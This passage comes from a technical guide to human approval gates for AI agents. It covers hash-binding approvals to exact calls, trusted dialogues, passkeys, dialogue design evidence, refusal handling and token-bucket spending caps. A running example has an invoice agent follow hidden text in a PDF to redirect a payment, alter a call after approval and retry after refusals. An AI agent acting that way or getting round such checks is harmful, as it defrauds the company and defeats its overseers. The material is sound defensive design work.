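The Northfield payment can go wrong at each of these points. Without truthful rendering, the dialogue could name the supplier's usual account while the call contains the one ending 9032. Without faithfulness, the dialogue could be accurate but omit the account number. Without a trusted path, an agent that operates the approver's screen could click "Allow" itself. If nothing binds the approval to execution, the approver could allow a payment to the right account and the money could still go to the wrong one.

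The trusted renderer, the program that meets the first condition, runs outside the agent's control and takes only the actual tool call as input. Kodathala and colleagues add the useful requirement that two different actions must never produce identical dialogues. A renderer that shortened account numbers to their last four digits would break this rule.

No program can fully meet the faithfulness condition for shell commands, because a command may start a compiled program that nobody can read. Weng therefore proposes a weaker condition based on the analyser, the part of the system that works out what an action does. The dialogue must show every relevant fact that the analyser can reliably extract and label anything it cannot classify as uninspectable or high risk. This is meant to prevent silent bypasses, in which a security-relevant action runs after a dialogue that neither showed the relevant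 fact nor included such a label.

Even perfect Consent Integrity does not guarantee a good decision, because an approver can misunderstand a truthful dialogue or not read it.

### From a held call to a single execution

The first step is to intercept the call, which works only if the agent has no other way to carry out the action. The company should therefore keep its bank credentials in the host program, where the agent cannot use them directly. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes AgentPass, an existing gateway that takes this approach. It keeps the credentials for a company's tools and gives agents only short-lived passes for particular tools.

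The host program then rewrites the call in a standard form, because the approval shouldn't depend on whether the amount is written as "£4,860" or "4860.00 GBP", or on the order of the parameters, which makes no difference to the bank. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway also turns file paths into full paths, puts email addresses in lower case and refuses any call with a parameter that the tool does not define.

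From the standard form, the host program computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, changing a single digit of the account number produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two actions that share one. The approval applies to this hash. In outline, the procedure is:

```
when the agent submits a call:
    action = standard_form(call)
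    hash   = SHA256(action)
    id     = new random number
    save id, action, hash, status = "waiting"
    show render(action) to the approver
    give the agent only the id

when the approver answers:
    check that the answer is theirs and covers this id and hash
    status  = "approved" or "refused"
    expires = now + 5 minutes

when the agent asks to run the call:
    in one indivisible step:
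        stop unless status is "approved" and now < expires
        if SHA256(standard_form(call)) differs from hash:
            status = "void", and stop
        status = "used"
    run the saved action
```

Suppose the agent proposes to pay Northfield at the account on file, and the automated reviewer is unsure and passes the call to a person. The approver compares the account numbers, sees that they match and allows the payment. The agent then reads the invoice again, follows the hidden text and asks to run the payment with a different account. The hashes below are invented and shortened:

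```
Approved 10:02   4,860.00 GBP to 00-11-22 3162 4417   hash 8f2c…
To run   10:04   4,860.00 GBP to 00-33-44 5538 9032   hash 51ab…
Result           hashes differ: approval void, nothing paid
```

Without the comparison, the attacker would have received the money even though the approver made no mistake. To pay the new account, the agent has to submit a new call, which produces a new dialogue with the mismatch at the top. The host program should also report the change to someone, because an agent has little reason to alter a payment after approval.

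In a simpler design, the agent sends only the identifier and the host program runs its saved copy of the call, so the altered account has no effect and Northfield gets paid. Kodathala and colleagues recommend running the saved copy in any case. The hash is still needed when the approver signs on another device or a different system carries out the action.

A browser agent's final request needs to be compared with what was approved, because it leaves from a web page that can change after the approval. Irshad and colleagues built a system that records the approved payee and amount, then checks them against the request as it leaves the browser. In one of their test scenarios, the payee changed between approval and payment. The false payment went through when there was no gate and when there was an ordinary approval dialogue, but this check stopped it.

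### What the hash has to cover

A hash can only detect changes to the data it covers. If the standard form of a payment contains "supplier 014" and the host program looks up the supplier's account later, someone can edit the supplier's record after the approval, and the hash will still match. The host program should look up the account before approval, show it to the approver and include it in the hash.

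Other actions have the same weakness. For a message that attaches `report.csv`, the hash has to cover the file's contents as well as its name. For a deletion, the hash should cover the list of files, since a pattern like `drafts/*` would also match a file saved there after the approval. The Makefile can change while the command `make clean && make` stays the same, so the host program has to run the command on the same copy of the files that it examined for the approval dialogue.

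Many developers rely on whatever approval feature their agent framework provides. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten frameworks, some with more than one approval mechanism, and could test eight mechanisms for binding. Three ran only what the person had approved, one gave partial protection, and four allowed the action to change after approval. OpenAI's Agents SDK passed because it ties each approval to one exact set of parameters and rejects anything else. The tests covered the frameworks' documented features, and teams can add the missing checks themselves. New versions may also behave differently. Developers who use an approval step should still test whether an action runs if a parameter changes after approval.

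### Single use and expiry

Binding an approval to a specific payment prevents a different payment from being sent, but it doesn't prevent the same payment from being sent twice. The host program therefore has to mark the approval as used before it sends the payment, in the same indivisible step as the other checks. If it marked the approval later, two requests arriving together could both pass the checks.

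The record that an approval has been used also has to stay outside the agent's saved state. In five of the mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues tested, restoring an earlier state of the agent's run also restored the approval, and the action ran twice. This could happen by accident, such as when a program recovers from a crash.

Single-use approvals cause a problem when the bank receives a payment but its reply gets lost, because the host program cannot tell whether the money moved and has already used the approval. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a solution for access requests. If the same caller repeats an identical request, the receiving system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. A payment service can do the same if the host program sends the approval's identifier with each attempt.

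An expiry time deals with changes outside the action itself. If Northfield withdrew an invoice hours after someone approved it, the payment's hash would still match. Tsipursky suggests that a permission for a narrowly defined action could last five minutes. In his example, an agent changes an order's quantity and delivery address two minutes after approval. A five-minute limit would not have stopped that change, but binding would have.

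Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* describes an approval step that can stay open for months without keeping the agent running. This suits an expense claim whose approver is on leave. But the supplier's record or the latest backup may have changed by the time the approver returns, so the host program should rebuild the dialogue when the approver opens it and check again just before it acts. In the access example from Biometric Update, the system confirms at the last moment that the employee still qualifies and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard.

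Some low-risk actions do not need a fresh approval each time. *SUDP* (2026), a proposed protocol for letting agents use passwords and keys, has each approval state the target, the recipient, an expiry time and the number of permitted uses. One use suits a transaction, while unlimited use may suit reading an inbox. Payments should stay at one use, because a careless approval that can be reused also covers later actions. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who says yes without reading 30% of the time. The success rate of one attack rose from 30% to 70% when the approval dialogue also offered to allow similar actions in future.

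If any part of this procedure fails, the action should not run. When the approval service is down, for example, the company's invoices have to wait. An Internet-Draft by Schrock, which proposes a way to record which named person authorised an action, formally requires the action to be blocked in such cases, so that missing evidence of approval never counts as permission.

### What the prototype could and could not read

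Weng built a prototype of about 500 lines of Python that analyses shell commands, writes the dialogue text and compares hashes. It exposed or flagged all 22 malicious examples written for the project. Weng warns against trusting this result because the same person wrote the examples and the analyser. Weng also tested the prototype on two independent collections.

The first collection, GTFOBins, is a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. It yielded 1,330 commands, and the prototype let 133 of them (10.0%) pass without a prompt. All 133 used programs on the prototype's trust list, which contains programs that may run without a prompt if the analyser detects nothing dangerous. The second collection, tldr-pages, contains 28,798 examples of normal command use. The prototype marked 87.0% of these as uninspectable, nearly always because the program was not on the trust list.

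A longer trust list would reduce the number of ordinary commands marked uninspectable, but someone could silently misuse each added tool. Weng reduced the silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0% by teaching the analyser to recognise more dangerous effects, but concludes that a program that only examines commands from the outside, before they run, cannot avoid this trade-off.

Of the 1,330 abusive commands, the prototype caught 90% but identified a specific danger in only 405, or about 30%. It labelled the other 792 that it caught only as "uninspectable", as it does most ordinary commands. A person who saw that label on nearly nine in ten harmless commands would soon stop paying attention to it. The label is accurate, but on its own it doesn't help the approver decide. A trial run like Caper's would give them more information.

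The tests also left out two parts of the design, which Weng assumed were in place. The prototype has no trusted path, meaning a protected place to show the dialogue and collect the answer. It also does not intercept commands in the operating system, although truthful rendering and binding depend on that interception. The prototype refused all three actions that changed after approval, but it could not have refused an action that never passed through it.

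The trade-off is much milder for a tool with fixed parameters, such as `pay_invoice`, because the host program has nothing to decode. This is a good reason to give the invoice agent a payment tool and no shell access.

### Signatures, online payments and the Bybit theft

The problem is older than AI agents. Someone who signs a digital document relies on a program to display it, and the display can differ from the data being signed. Specialists call the requirement that the two match "what you see is what you sign". Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency, try to meet it by showing the transaction details on their own screen, without relying on the computer's software. Weng adapted Consent Integrity from this work and notes that the requirement is harder to meet with agents, because the component that normally writes the description is the one under attack, and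 because the real action may be a low-level command that means little to a person until a program decodes it.

EU law applies a similar idea, called dynamic linking, to online payments. Article 5, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires the payment provider to tell the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either one invalidates it. The regulation does not prescribe a technology, and according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), the codes can be based on one-time passwords, digital signatures or other cryptographic methods. The UK has kept the rule in the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*.

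For a batch of payments, the rule ties the code to the total amount and the specified payees, according to an EBA answer about batches with thousands of account numbers. An agent's approval should be stricter, with a hash that covers each payment's payee, account and amount as a unit. If the invoice company approves its four daily payments together, a hash of only the total and the payees would let the agent move money from one supplier's payment to another's.

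The amount and payee are also not enough for other kinds of action. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a dialogue that showed only those two details, although the system still bound the approval to the whole call. With an approver who reads the main fields but sometimes misses a difference, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% when the dialogue showed everything. The shorter dialogue left out an email's text and any extra recipient, either of which can do harm.

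The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit shows how much approvers rely on the display to know what they are approving. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion and dates it to around 21 February 2025. The wallet required approval from several people. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, which relies on an investigator at the analysis company Chainalysis, the signers saw a legitimate transaction on their screens but approved a different one without checking the full details on their hardware devices.

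Truthful rendering failed in this theft. Binding would not have prevented it, because the transaction the signers approved on their devices was the one that ran. If the display is false, binding only ensures that the attacker's action runs exactly as written. Having several signers did not help, because they all saw the same false display. A company that asks two managers to approve large payments has the same weakness if both rely on the same dialogue program.

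Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends checking each transaction with an independent program on a separate secure computer, then comparing the resulting hash byte by byte with the one on the hardware wallet. That is reasonable for a rare transfer worth millions, but few people would do it for four invoices a day. The invoice company could instead use a second program that shares no code with the first to read the saved call and confirm that the dialogue shows the same payee, account and amount.

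### What a click, a passkey and a second device prove

Once the dialogue is truthful, the company still has to know that the answer came from the right person. The available methods prove different things:

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in the agent's chat | Someone or something with access to the chat replied | Whether the agent or an attacker wrote the reply |
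| Click in a trusted dialogue on the agent's computer | Someone at that computer allowed the displayed action, if the agent cannot control the dialogue | Who clicked, and whether other software has taken over the computer |
| One-time code | Someone had access to the code | Which action the person meant to allow, unless the code is specific to it |
| Passkey that signs the action's hash | The registered key approved this exact action | What the person saw on the screen |
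| The same passkey, with the dialogue on a separate device | As above, even if an attacker controls the agent's computer | Whether the person read and understood the dialogue |

A passkey is a secret key, usually held on a phone, laptop or security key, that signs a value sent by a website. In an ordinary login, the value is random and the signature proves only that the key's owner signed in. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway puts the action's hash into that value, so the signature covers the action itself. This difference matters when a product claims to offer "passkey approval". Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that iProov, which sells face checks, is concerned about agents that can show a valid passkey login when nobody has verified what the user wanted.

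Evidence that a person was involved also varies in strength. Gervais, in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask*, sets out the distinctions in WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys. A test of user presence shows that someone interacted with the device, typically by touching it. User verification adds a PIN, password or biometric check. Neither tests liveness, which is whether a face or fingerprint came from a living person at that moment. A camera can also recognise a face while its owner is doing something else, so the US standards agency NIST requires a deliberate step, such as tapping a button, to establish intent. The tap shows that the person meant to identify themselves, but not that they agreed to any particular payment.

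iProov has published an experimental specification, called HAPS, that links proof of a person's presence and approval to one machine-readable action. According to Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, it leaves open how a system should prove presence. The company has released only part of a working implementation and has invited criticism.

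Another limit of passkeys is that the device holding the key signs the hash without displaying the action, so the approver has to trust the page that displays it. The Bybit case shows why this is a risk. Kodathala and colleagues analysed their design with a program that checks security protocols mathematically. It confirmed that only approved actions can run if three assumptions hold: the page shows the action that the key will sign, only the true owner can register the first passkey, and the approver decides from the trusted details and ignores the agent's explanation. When they removed any one of these assumptions, the program found an attack.

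Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from a second device in their experiments. A trusted dialogue on the agent's computer did as well as one on a phone in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons, and the other three differed only because the phone version could grant permission for later actions. But none of the experiments gave the attacker control of the computer's display, which is when a phone should help most. They think a second device is worth adding if the agent's computer might be compromised, or if the company may later have to prove to someone else that the action was approved.

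If the invoice agent runs on a server and its approver opens the dialogue on an office laptop, the laptop is already a separate device, so a phone adds less. The case for moving the approval to a phone is much stronger when the agent runs on the approver's own laptop and can operate the mouse.

Several vendors now sell systems for approving actions on a separate device. IBM describes a joint system with Auth0 and Yubico that uses a standard called CIBA to send a named person a request with details such as the amount. Kodathala and colleagues point out that CIBA does not produce the person's signature over those details, and that the details come from the system that made the request. A buyer should therefore ask which program writes them and whether the agent can influence it. Common standards for payments are still in development. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents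 from going rogue* (2026) reports that the alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards, has begun work based on proposals from Google and Mastercard. In Google's proposal, the user signs a purchase after seeing it on a trusted display.

A signature over the exact action also gives the company a record it can check later. Tsipursky recommends recording the agent, the limits of its authority, the person who answered, the version of the action they saw and their decision. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) similarly proposes records that tie each action to the agent's credential and the person who authorised it. None of the frameworks Kodathala and colleagues examined appears to produce a signed record that an outsider could verify.

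Such a record would establish who approved the false Northfield payment, but only after the money had been sent. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, and a fingerprint check would only have confirmed that they were present.

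## Wording, layout and deliberate delays

Once the designer has chosen which facts to show and tied the approval to one action, they still have to decide where each fact goes, what the buttons say and how much effort it takes to press them.

### Order, emphasis and buttons

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the dialogue with the fewest bad approvals began with an exact quote of the user's own restriction. The agent's earlier steps appeared below it, beside the pending action, and a short statement of the consequence sat directly above the buttons. Participants still had to compare that statement with the restriction themselves. They scored 81.7% on comprehension questions with this dialogue and 57.1% with the short description. However, when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with this layout, the same number as with the plain log.

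Putting the request first suits a deletion, because the user wrote what to delete. For the Northfield payment, the two account numbers should come first, because the user never mentioned an account in the request.

Emphasis works only if most of the dialogue is plain. If every payment has a red border and four bold lines, the approver can't tell which line matters. The host program should highlight a field only when it differs from the record or the request.

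Hospital studies offer some evidence that a well-chosen visual cue can reduce errors without slowing anyone down. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers about 2.56 million orders for 71,851 patients, and links a photograph in the record's banner to fewer orders for the wrong patient. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) studied a children's hospital system in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*. They found that photographs were associated with 40% lower odds of staff withdrawing and re-entering an order, which they used as a sign of a wrong-patient error. Both studies are observational, so patients with photographs may have differed in other ways. A photograph helps only because it differs from patient to patient. A supplier's logo might help an approver notice a payment to the wrong supplier, but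 it would look the same above either Northfield account.

The buttons should name the action. "Pay £4,860 to the new account" and "Don't pay" give approvers the main fact even if they read nothing else, whereas "Yes" and "No" depend on a question they may have skipped. Shorter text isn't necessarily better. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested an installation dialogue that cut the options down to a few words and moved the warning into the text above. This version did poorly enough that the researchers left it out of their next experiment.

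No approve button should be preselected. A dialogue can appear while the approver is typing in another window, and if "Pay" has the keyboard focus, the next press of Enter sends the money. Closing the window should work, because people will try it, and it should count as no approval. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, removed a dummy close button from their test dialogues after it confused participants, who tried to dismiss the message with it.

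### When nobody answers

An unanswered request must never count as approval, because an attacker could then get an action approved by sending the request while the approver is asleep. The host program should let the request expire and record "no answer" rather than a refusal, so that the agent may submit the action again when the approver is back.

Before a request expires, the host program can remind the approver once and then pass the request to a named deputy. The time limit should depend on the work. An invoice due on Friday can wait overnight, while a developer watching a coding agent might reasonably get ten minutes to respond. Very short limits are a mistake. Busse and colleagues found that 30 seconds was barely enough for participants to read their first dialogue carefully, and removed the limit for that dialogue. The two fuller dialogues that Hossain and colleagues tested had median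 decision times of 33 and 39 seconds, so a 30-second limit would have cut off more than half of those decisions.

While it waits, the agent can continue with other work that doesn't depend on the answer. It shouldn't treat silence as a reason to look for another way to make the same payment.

### Making people look at the critical field

Some services ask users to retype a project's name before deleting it. Other designs make users wait, or move the mouse across the important field, before the risky button works. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues call such designs attractors and tested several in realistic conditions.

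Researchers recruited people online to review three games. They secretly ran the third game's website, which showed what looked like a system dialogue asking to install software. The dialogue listed the publisher as Microsoft for some people and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. Each of the 2,277 participants saw one version of the dialogue once.

A separate experiment tested the devices on 872 people who repeatedly dismissed the same dialogue for two and a half minutes. During that time, one field in the dialogue displayed a useless count. The field then changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The researchers measured how many people followed this instruction the first time it appeared.

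| Device | Installed from the false publisher | Installed from the real publisher | Noticed the change after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 63% | 14% |
| Yellow highlight | 39% | 65% | 15% |
| Animated highlight, then a delay | 31% | 60% | 59% |
| Animated highlight, then gradual reveal of the text | 34% | 64% | 56% |
| Swipe the mouse across the field | 36% | 56% | 58% |
| Retype the field | 32% | 60% | 73% |

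The yellow highlight worked well when people first saw it but had almost no effect after repetition. Every device that delayed people still worked far better than the plain dialogue. The set-up could explain part of that gap, since people shown the plain dialogue clicked faster and saw more dialogues before the change. But when the researchers stopped a plain-dialogue group after 22 dialogues, roughly as many as the other groups saw, only 13% noticed the change.

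Retyping made people read the publisher's name but did not make them act on it. Of the 96 people asked to retype a false publisher's name, 31 still installed the software, and 23 of those 31 could pick out the misspelt name afterwards. Of the 53 who installed it without any such device, only 9 could. An approver who carefully types a wrong account number may likewise see nothing wrong with it, so the dialogue also needs to show the account on file.

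The length of the delay seems to matter less than its presence. Another experiment tested 573 people with a dialogue asking for access to files. Increasing the delay from five to ten seconds reduced approvals of the dangerous request from 27% to 19%, but it also reduced approvals of the harmless request from 36% to 24%. The longer wait seems mainly to have made people give up, though these groups had fewer than 40 people each.

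At an approval gate, a device such as retyping has to make the approver check the field that could be wrong. Retyping the amount might expose a payment of £48,600 in place of £4,860, but it would not expose the false Northfield payment, where the amount is correct. In the deletion example, someone who must type `catalogue` might notice that they expected `catalogue/drafts`.

### Whether the effect survives repetition

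The repetition experiment could compare devices only among people who were already tired of the dialogue. *Harder to Ignore?*, a follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added groups that had seen it only a few times. Without a device, the share of people who noticed the change fell about threefold as repetition increased. It didn't fall with swiping or retyping, and the researchers concluded that these two devices appeared resilient to habituation.

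Busse and colleagues repeated the swipe test with the original software and got a less encouraging result. The table shows the share of people who noticed the change at once.

| Dialogues seen beforehand | No device, original | No device, repeat | Swipe, original | Swipe, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

Swiping still more than doubled the noticing rate after 20 dialogues, but this time repetition seemed to make it less effective. Each group had about 90 to 115 people, so the fall from 55% to 37% in the repeat is hard to put down to chance.

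Their main study, with 1,236 people, came closer to a real decision. Participants had to open messages signed by a university and reject those signed "Unknown", and some lost a cash bonus if they opened a bad one. The share of wrong answers was 16 percentage points higher after people had seen 20 routine dialogues. Swiping offset about 15 of those points, but it made no clear difference for people who had seen only one or three dialogues. The threat of losing up to 50 cents cut wrong answers by 12 to 14 points. This gives some reason to hope that people guarding their own company's money do better than volunteers with nothing at stake.

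Changing the look of a warning is another way to slow habituation. Busse and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which warnings that varied in appearance held attention better than identical ones, including over a week. Holding attention doesn't guarantee a correct decision, though, and approvers who are used to a changing dialogue may not recognise a forged one. A safer version keeps every field in its usual place and changes the overall appearance only for exceptional requests. At the very least, the dialogue shouldn't resemble everyday notifications, because people who have learned to dismiss those also pay less attention to a rare warning that looks similar.

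These experiments lasted from minutes to a week, and none involved an AI agent. They support using a device on rare, serious requests, but they don't show what an approver will do after six months.

### Number matching in login approvals

Login systems have had a similar problem. Many companies protect accounts with push requests. When someone enters the password, the account's owner gets a phone message with "Approve" and "Deny" buttons. An attacker with a stolen password can trigger these requests as often as they like. In September 2022, an attacker did this to an Uber contractor, who refused at first but eventually approved one.

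The attacker could send each sign-in request with no effort, and the request gave the phone's owner very little information. An attacker needs only one approval, and some people approve by accident, because they assume that one of their own devices is signing in, or just to stop the phone from buzzing.

With number matching, the login screen displays a short number, usually two digits, and the owner must type it into the phone app. An owner who isn't logging in doesn't see the number, so a reflexive tap no longer lets anyone in. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for push requests in its Authenticator app in May 2023.

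Number matching doesn't stop an attacker who can pass the number on to the account's owner. The attacker can phone the owner, pose as the IT department and read the number out, or build a fake login page that displays the number from the real one. The US cybersecurity agency CISA therefore treats number matching as a stopgap for organisations that can't yet adopt phishing-resistant logins.

Adding number matching to an agent's approval dialogue would achieve little. The invoice agent really does work for the approver, so a random code would match whether the payment went to the account ending 4417 or the one ending 9032. Number matching works for logins because the account owner needs information that the login request doesn't contain. For a changed bank account, the approver could get such information from the supplier.

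Suppose the dialogue hides the last four digits of the new account and asks the approver to phone Northfield and enter the digits it gives. Northfield reads out 4417, but the account in the payment request ends in 9032, so the host program blocks the payment. If the digits match, the dialogue shows the full number before the approver can pay. This check takes several minutes, so it suits only new and changed accounts. It will not catch a fraudulent account if the approver phones a number printed on a forged invoice or copies the digits from the invoice to save time.

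### Twelve invoices in one run

After a long weekend, the invoice agent has 12 payments ready. Each is below the company's £10,000 limit, but suppose the company also wants a person to approve any run with a total above that amount. Twelve separate dialogues would train the approver to click through them, while a single "Approve all" button would bury the Northfield payment in a list. The host program can instead sort the run before displaying it:

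```
Payment run: 12 invoices, total 32,175.00 pounds sterling

CHANGED ACCOUNT (1 invoice)
Northfield Paper                             4,860.00
  Pay to:   00-33-44  5538 9032  (text in NP-0347.pdf)
  On file:  00-11-22  3162 4417  (used for 31 payments)
  [Check with supplier]   [Don't pay]

ROUTINE (11 invoices)                       27,315.00
  Accounts on file and unchanged, amounts match orders,
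  no earlier payment for any of these invoices
  Largest: Harbour Print, 6,940.00          [Show all 11]
  [Pay these 11]          [Don't pay these]
```

The exception comes first because people often check only the top of a list. It has its own buttons, so a reviewer can't approve it by accident along with the routine invoices, and the other 11 suppliers don't have to wait while someone phones Northfield. The reviewer can use the total to spot a problem that no single line shows, such as a payment run twice the usual size.

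The host program has to decide which invoices are routine, using the company's own records. If the agent sorted the list, hidden text could cause it to put Northfield in the second group. The tests for routine invoices should be strict, because an attacker will aim for the group that gets less attention. A new supplier, a recently edited record or an amount without a matching order should each move an invoice to the top. If eight of the 12 invoices end up there, the company should stop the run and find out why.

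The grouped layout also makes better use of the approver's time. At 15 seconds each, 12 separate dialogues take three minutes, most of it spent on payments with nothing wrong. The grouped layout lets the approver spend most of that time on one account number. This argument is based on how people read lists and still needs to be tested with planted errors.

### Answers other than yes and no

An approver with only two buttons may approve a nearly correct action because refusing it seems excessive. They may also refuse one payment when they really want the agent to stop. A gate for serious actions should offer more choices:

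| Answer | What the host program does |
|---|---|
| Change a value | Builds a new action with the corrected value, shows it again and asks for a fresh approval |
| Ask why | Keeps the call waiting and shows where each value came from, then the agent's explanation, labelled as such |
| Refuse this action | Discards the call and lets the agent propose something different |
| Refuse the approach | Blocks other calls that would lead to the same result |
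| Stop the agent | Blocks all further calls and cancels every approval still waiting |

Editing is often the quickest fix. The approver could replace the account ending 9032 with the one on file, and Northfield would get its money.

One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues asks an agent why when it proposes to delete something. "Ask why" needs care, though, because an agent that has followed hidden text may give a persuasive answer. The host program should show its own record of sources first, since "text in invoice NP-0347.pdf" is a better answer than the agent is likely to give.

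Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between refusing a single action and refusing a whole approach. In their example, "you may not read my passwords file" leaves the agent free to find the password elsewhere, while a broader refusal rules out any action that needs the password. The host program can reliably enforce a broader refusal only if it is a rule that software can check. The dialogue should therefore offer a few concrete choices, such as "no payments to this account" or "no payments to any new account today". An approver can also type a refusal in their own words, but an automated reviewer then has to interpret it and may get it wrong.

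The stop button must act on the host program, because a chat message asking the agent to stop is only more text for the model to read, as Yue discovered with her inbox.

### What the agent may do after a refusal

Agents normally look for another route when something fails. This is useful when a website is down, but after a refusal it can wear the approver out just as repeated login requests do. Suppose that someone refuses a bad request 90% of the time and each request is an independent trial. The chance that at least one of *n* requests gets through is:

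1 − 0.9ⁿ

That is 10% for one request, 41% for five and 65% for ten. Real decisions aren't independent, because a second request might make the approver suspicious or convince them that the agent needs the payment. Either way, the agent shouldn't get unlimited attempts.

The host program can enforce this with four rules:

1. Tell the agent that a person refused, and pass on any reason the person gave.
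2. Block the same action for the rest of the task without asking again. The comparison should use the account or target, because changing the amount by a penny produces a new hash.
3. If the agent proposes something related, send it to the same approver with the earlier refusal at the top of the dialogue. Otherwise the agent could try one manager after another.
4. After a second refusal for the same purpose, end that part of the work and hand it back to the user.

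For Northfield, the second rule would block a payment of £4,859 to the account ending 9032 as well as one of £4,860. The agent could still propose to pay the account on file, which is what the company wants. The agent should also be able to report that it couldn't finish the task, and its instructions should treat this as acceptable. The rules apply whether or not the agent follows those instructions.

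### Whether friction drives people to switch the gate off

One objection to these measures is that people will remove a gate that annoys them. Many Claude Code users have already bypassed its prompts, and a practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues called reading and approving each request "really exhausting". A participant in *When Should Users Check?* would rather do the work personally than check every step an agent takes.

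The experiments support part of this objection. In the file-access experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, 57% of people granted the harmless request when the dialogue had no device, compared with 23% when they had to retype a field. Only 30 people saw the retyping version, but a company would notice a drop in legitimate work anywhere near that large. Participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues also found the fuller dialogues more tiring, rating the workload at about 43 or 44 out of 100, compared with 27 for the short description.

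*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) summarises earlier research on deliberate pauses in conversations with AI, which found that people skimmed when there was too little friction and that too much became a burden. Li and colleagues similarly recommend warnings that interrupt people but make checking easy. Neither specifies how many seconds of delay would suit a payment or a deletion.

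The total delay depends mostly on how often the device appears. Once people had learned to swipe, it added three or four seconds per dialogue. For someone who approves 200 calls a day, that is 10 to 13 minutes, which is good reason to look for a way around it. For five calls a day, it is at most 20 seconds. A company that can't reduce the number of prompts should leave these devices out, because when people ignore the prompts, the devices add delay but little safety.

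Giving people a legitimate way to see fewer prompts also helps. Salerno and colleagues found that 56.1% of the practitioners they surveyed wanted finer control over what agents may do. One wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay constant attention. A narrow rule that skips the prompt for payments to Northfield's usual account meets that wish and still requires approval if the account changes. The approver should be able to propose such a rule from the dialogue, but turning off the approval gate for payments should require a second person who isn't the one being interrupted.

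## Setting rate limits and spending caps

Some harmful calls will get past both the automated reviewer and the approver. A rate limit caps how much the company can lose to them before someone notices, and the company can calculate that maximum in advance.

As with approvals, the host program or the payment service, not the agent, has to enforce the limit. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) apply the same principle to whole applications in *Agent-Native Applications*, which proposes an architecture that constrains agents without relying on their self-restraint.

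### The token bucket and the largest possible loss

A common way to limit calls is the token bucket, a method from network engineering. The host program keeps a count of tokens, the bucket, that grows by *r* an hour up to a maximum of *b*. Each payment uses one token, and if less than one is left, the next payment has to wait. The capacity *b* limits how many payments the agent can make at once, and *r* limits its average rate over a long period.

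*Token Bucket Rate Limiting* proves an upper limit on what can pass. In *T* hours, the agent can use the tokens that were in the bucket at the start, which is at most *b*, and the tokens that arrive during that time, which is at most *rT*. So:

number of payments ≤ *b* + *rT*

If no payment can exceed *v*, the loss has a limit too:

loss ≤ *v*(*b* + *rT*)

For the invoice company, take *b* = 3, *r* = 0.5 and *v* = £5,000. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions from 09:00, with a full bucket, can do no worse than this over eight hours:

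```
09:00   3 payments (bucket now empty)
11:00   1 payment
13:00   1 payment
15:00   1 payment
17:00   1 payment
Total   7 payments, at most £35,000
```

The usual four invoices a day fit within this limit, but if all four arrive at 09:00, the last waits until 11:00. An invoice above £5,000, such as Harbour Print's for £6,940, needs an exception from whoever sets the limits.

The bound grows until someone stops the agent. If the agent can pay around the clock, it can make at most 15 payments (£75,000) in a day and 87 (£435,000) in a week. Blocking payments outside an eight-hour working day brings the daily maximum back to seven. An alarm on unusual activity lowers the bound by shortening *T*.

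A daily value cap of £15,000 lowers the worst case for the eight hours from £35,000 to £15,000. It should rarely block legitimate payments. The 12 invoices in the earlier payment run averaged about £2,700, so a normal day of four invoices totals roughly £10,700.

The bucket is still useful alongside the cap. If the daily total resets at midnight, an agent with only a value cap could spend £15,000 at 23:59 and another £15,000 two minutes later. With the bucket as well, six payments of £5,000 take at least six hours. Applying the cap to a rolling 24-hour total prevents the agent from spending twice the cap around midnight.

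*Token Bucket Rate Limiting* also describes a version for data traffic that uses one token per byte. For payments, the equivalent is one token per pound. But a bucket that holds 15,000 tokens and refills over a day can let £30,000 through in 24 hours, because the agent can spend the full bucket and then the refill. A rolling total is easier to understand when the company wants a fixed daily maximum.

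The bound holds only if the program counts correctly. Scrimba's programming lesson *Token bucket* points out that two simultaneous requests can both read the last token before either one removes it. It mentions a case in which 400 simultaneous requests got through a limit of 100 this way. The host program therefore has to check the limit and deduct the token in one indivisible step, as it does when it marks an approval as used. It also has to keep fractions of a token. If the bucket refills at half a token an hour, a program that rounds down every hour would never add a token.

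### Why counting calls is not enough

A gate with a simpler rule than the invoice company's might require a person's approval for payments of £500 or more and run everything else automatically. An agent under an attacker's control could then make thirty payments of £490 without approval. They would total £14,700, which is also just under a daily cap of £15,000. The token bucket would spread the payments over 54 hours but still allow them all.

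To catch this, the host program has to add up value in several ways at once:

| Running total | What it catches |
|---|---|
| To each payee | Payments split across several accounts in one supplier's name |
| To each bank account | Payments to one account under several suppliers' names |
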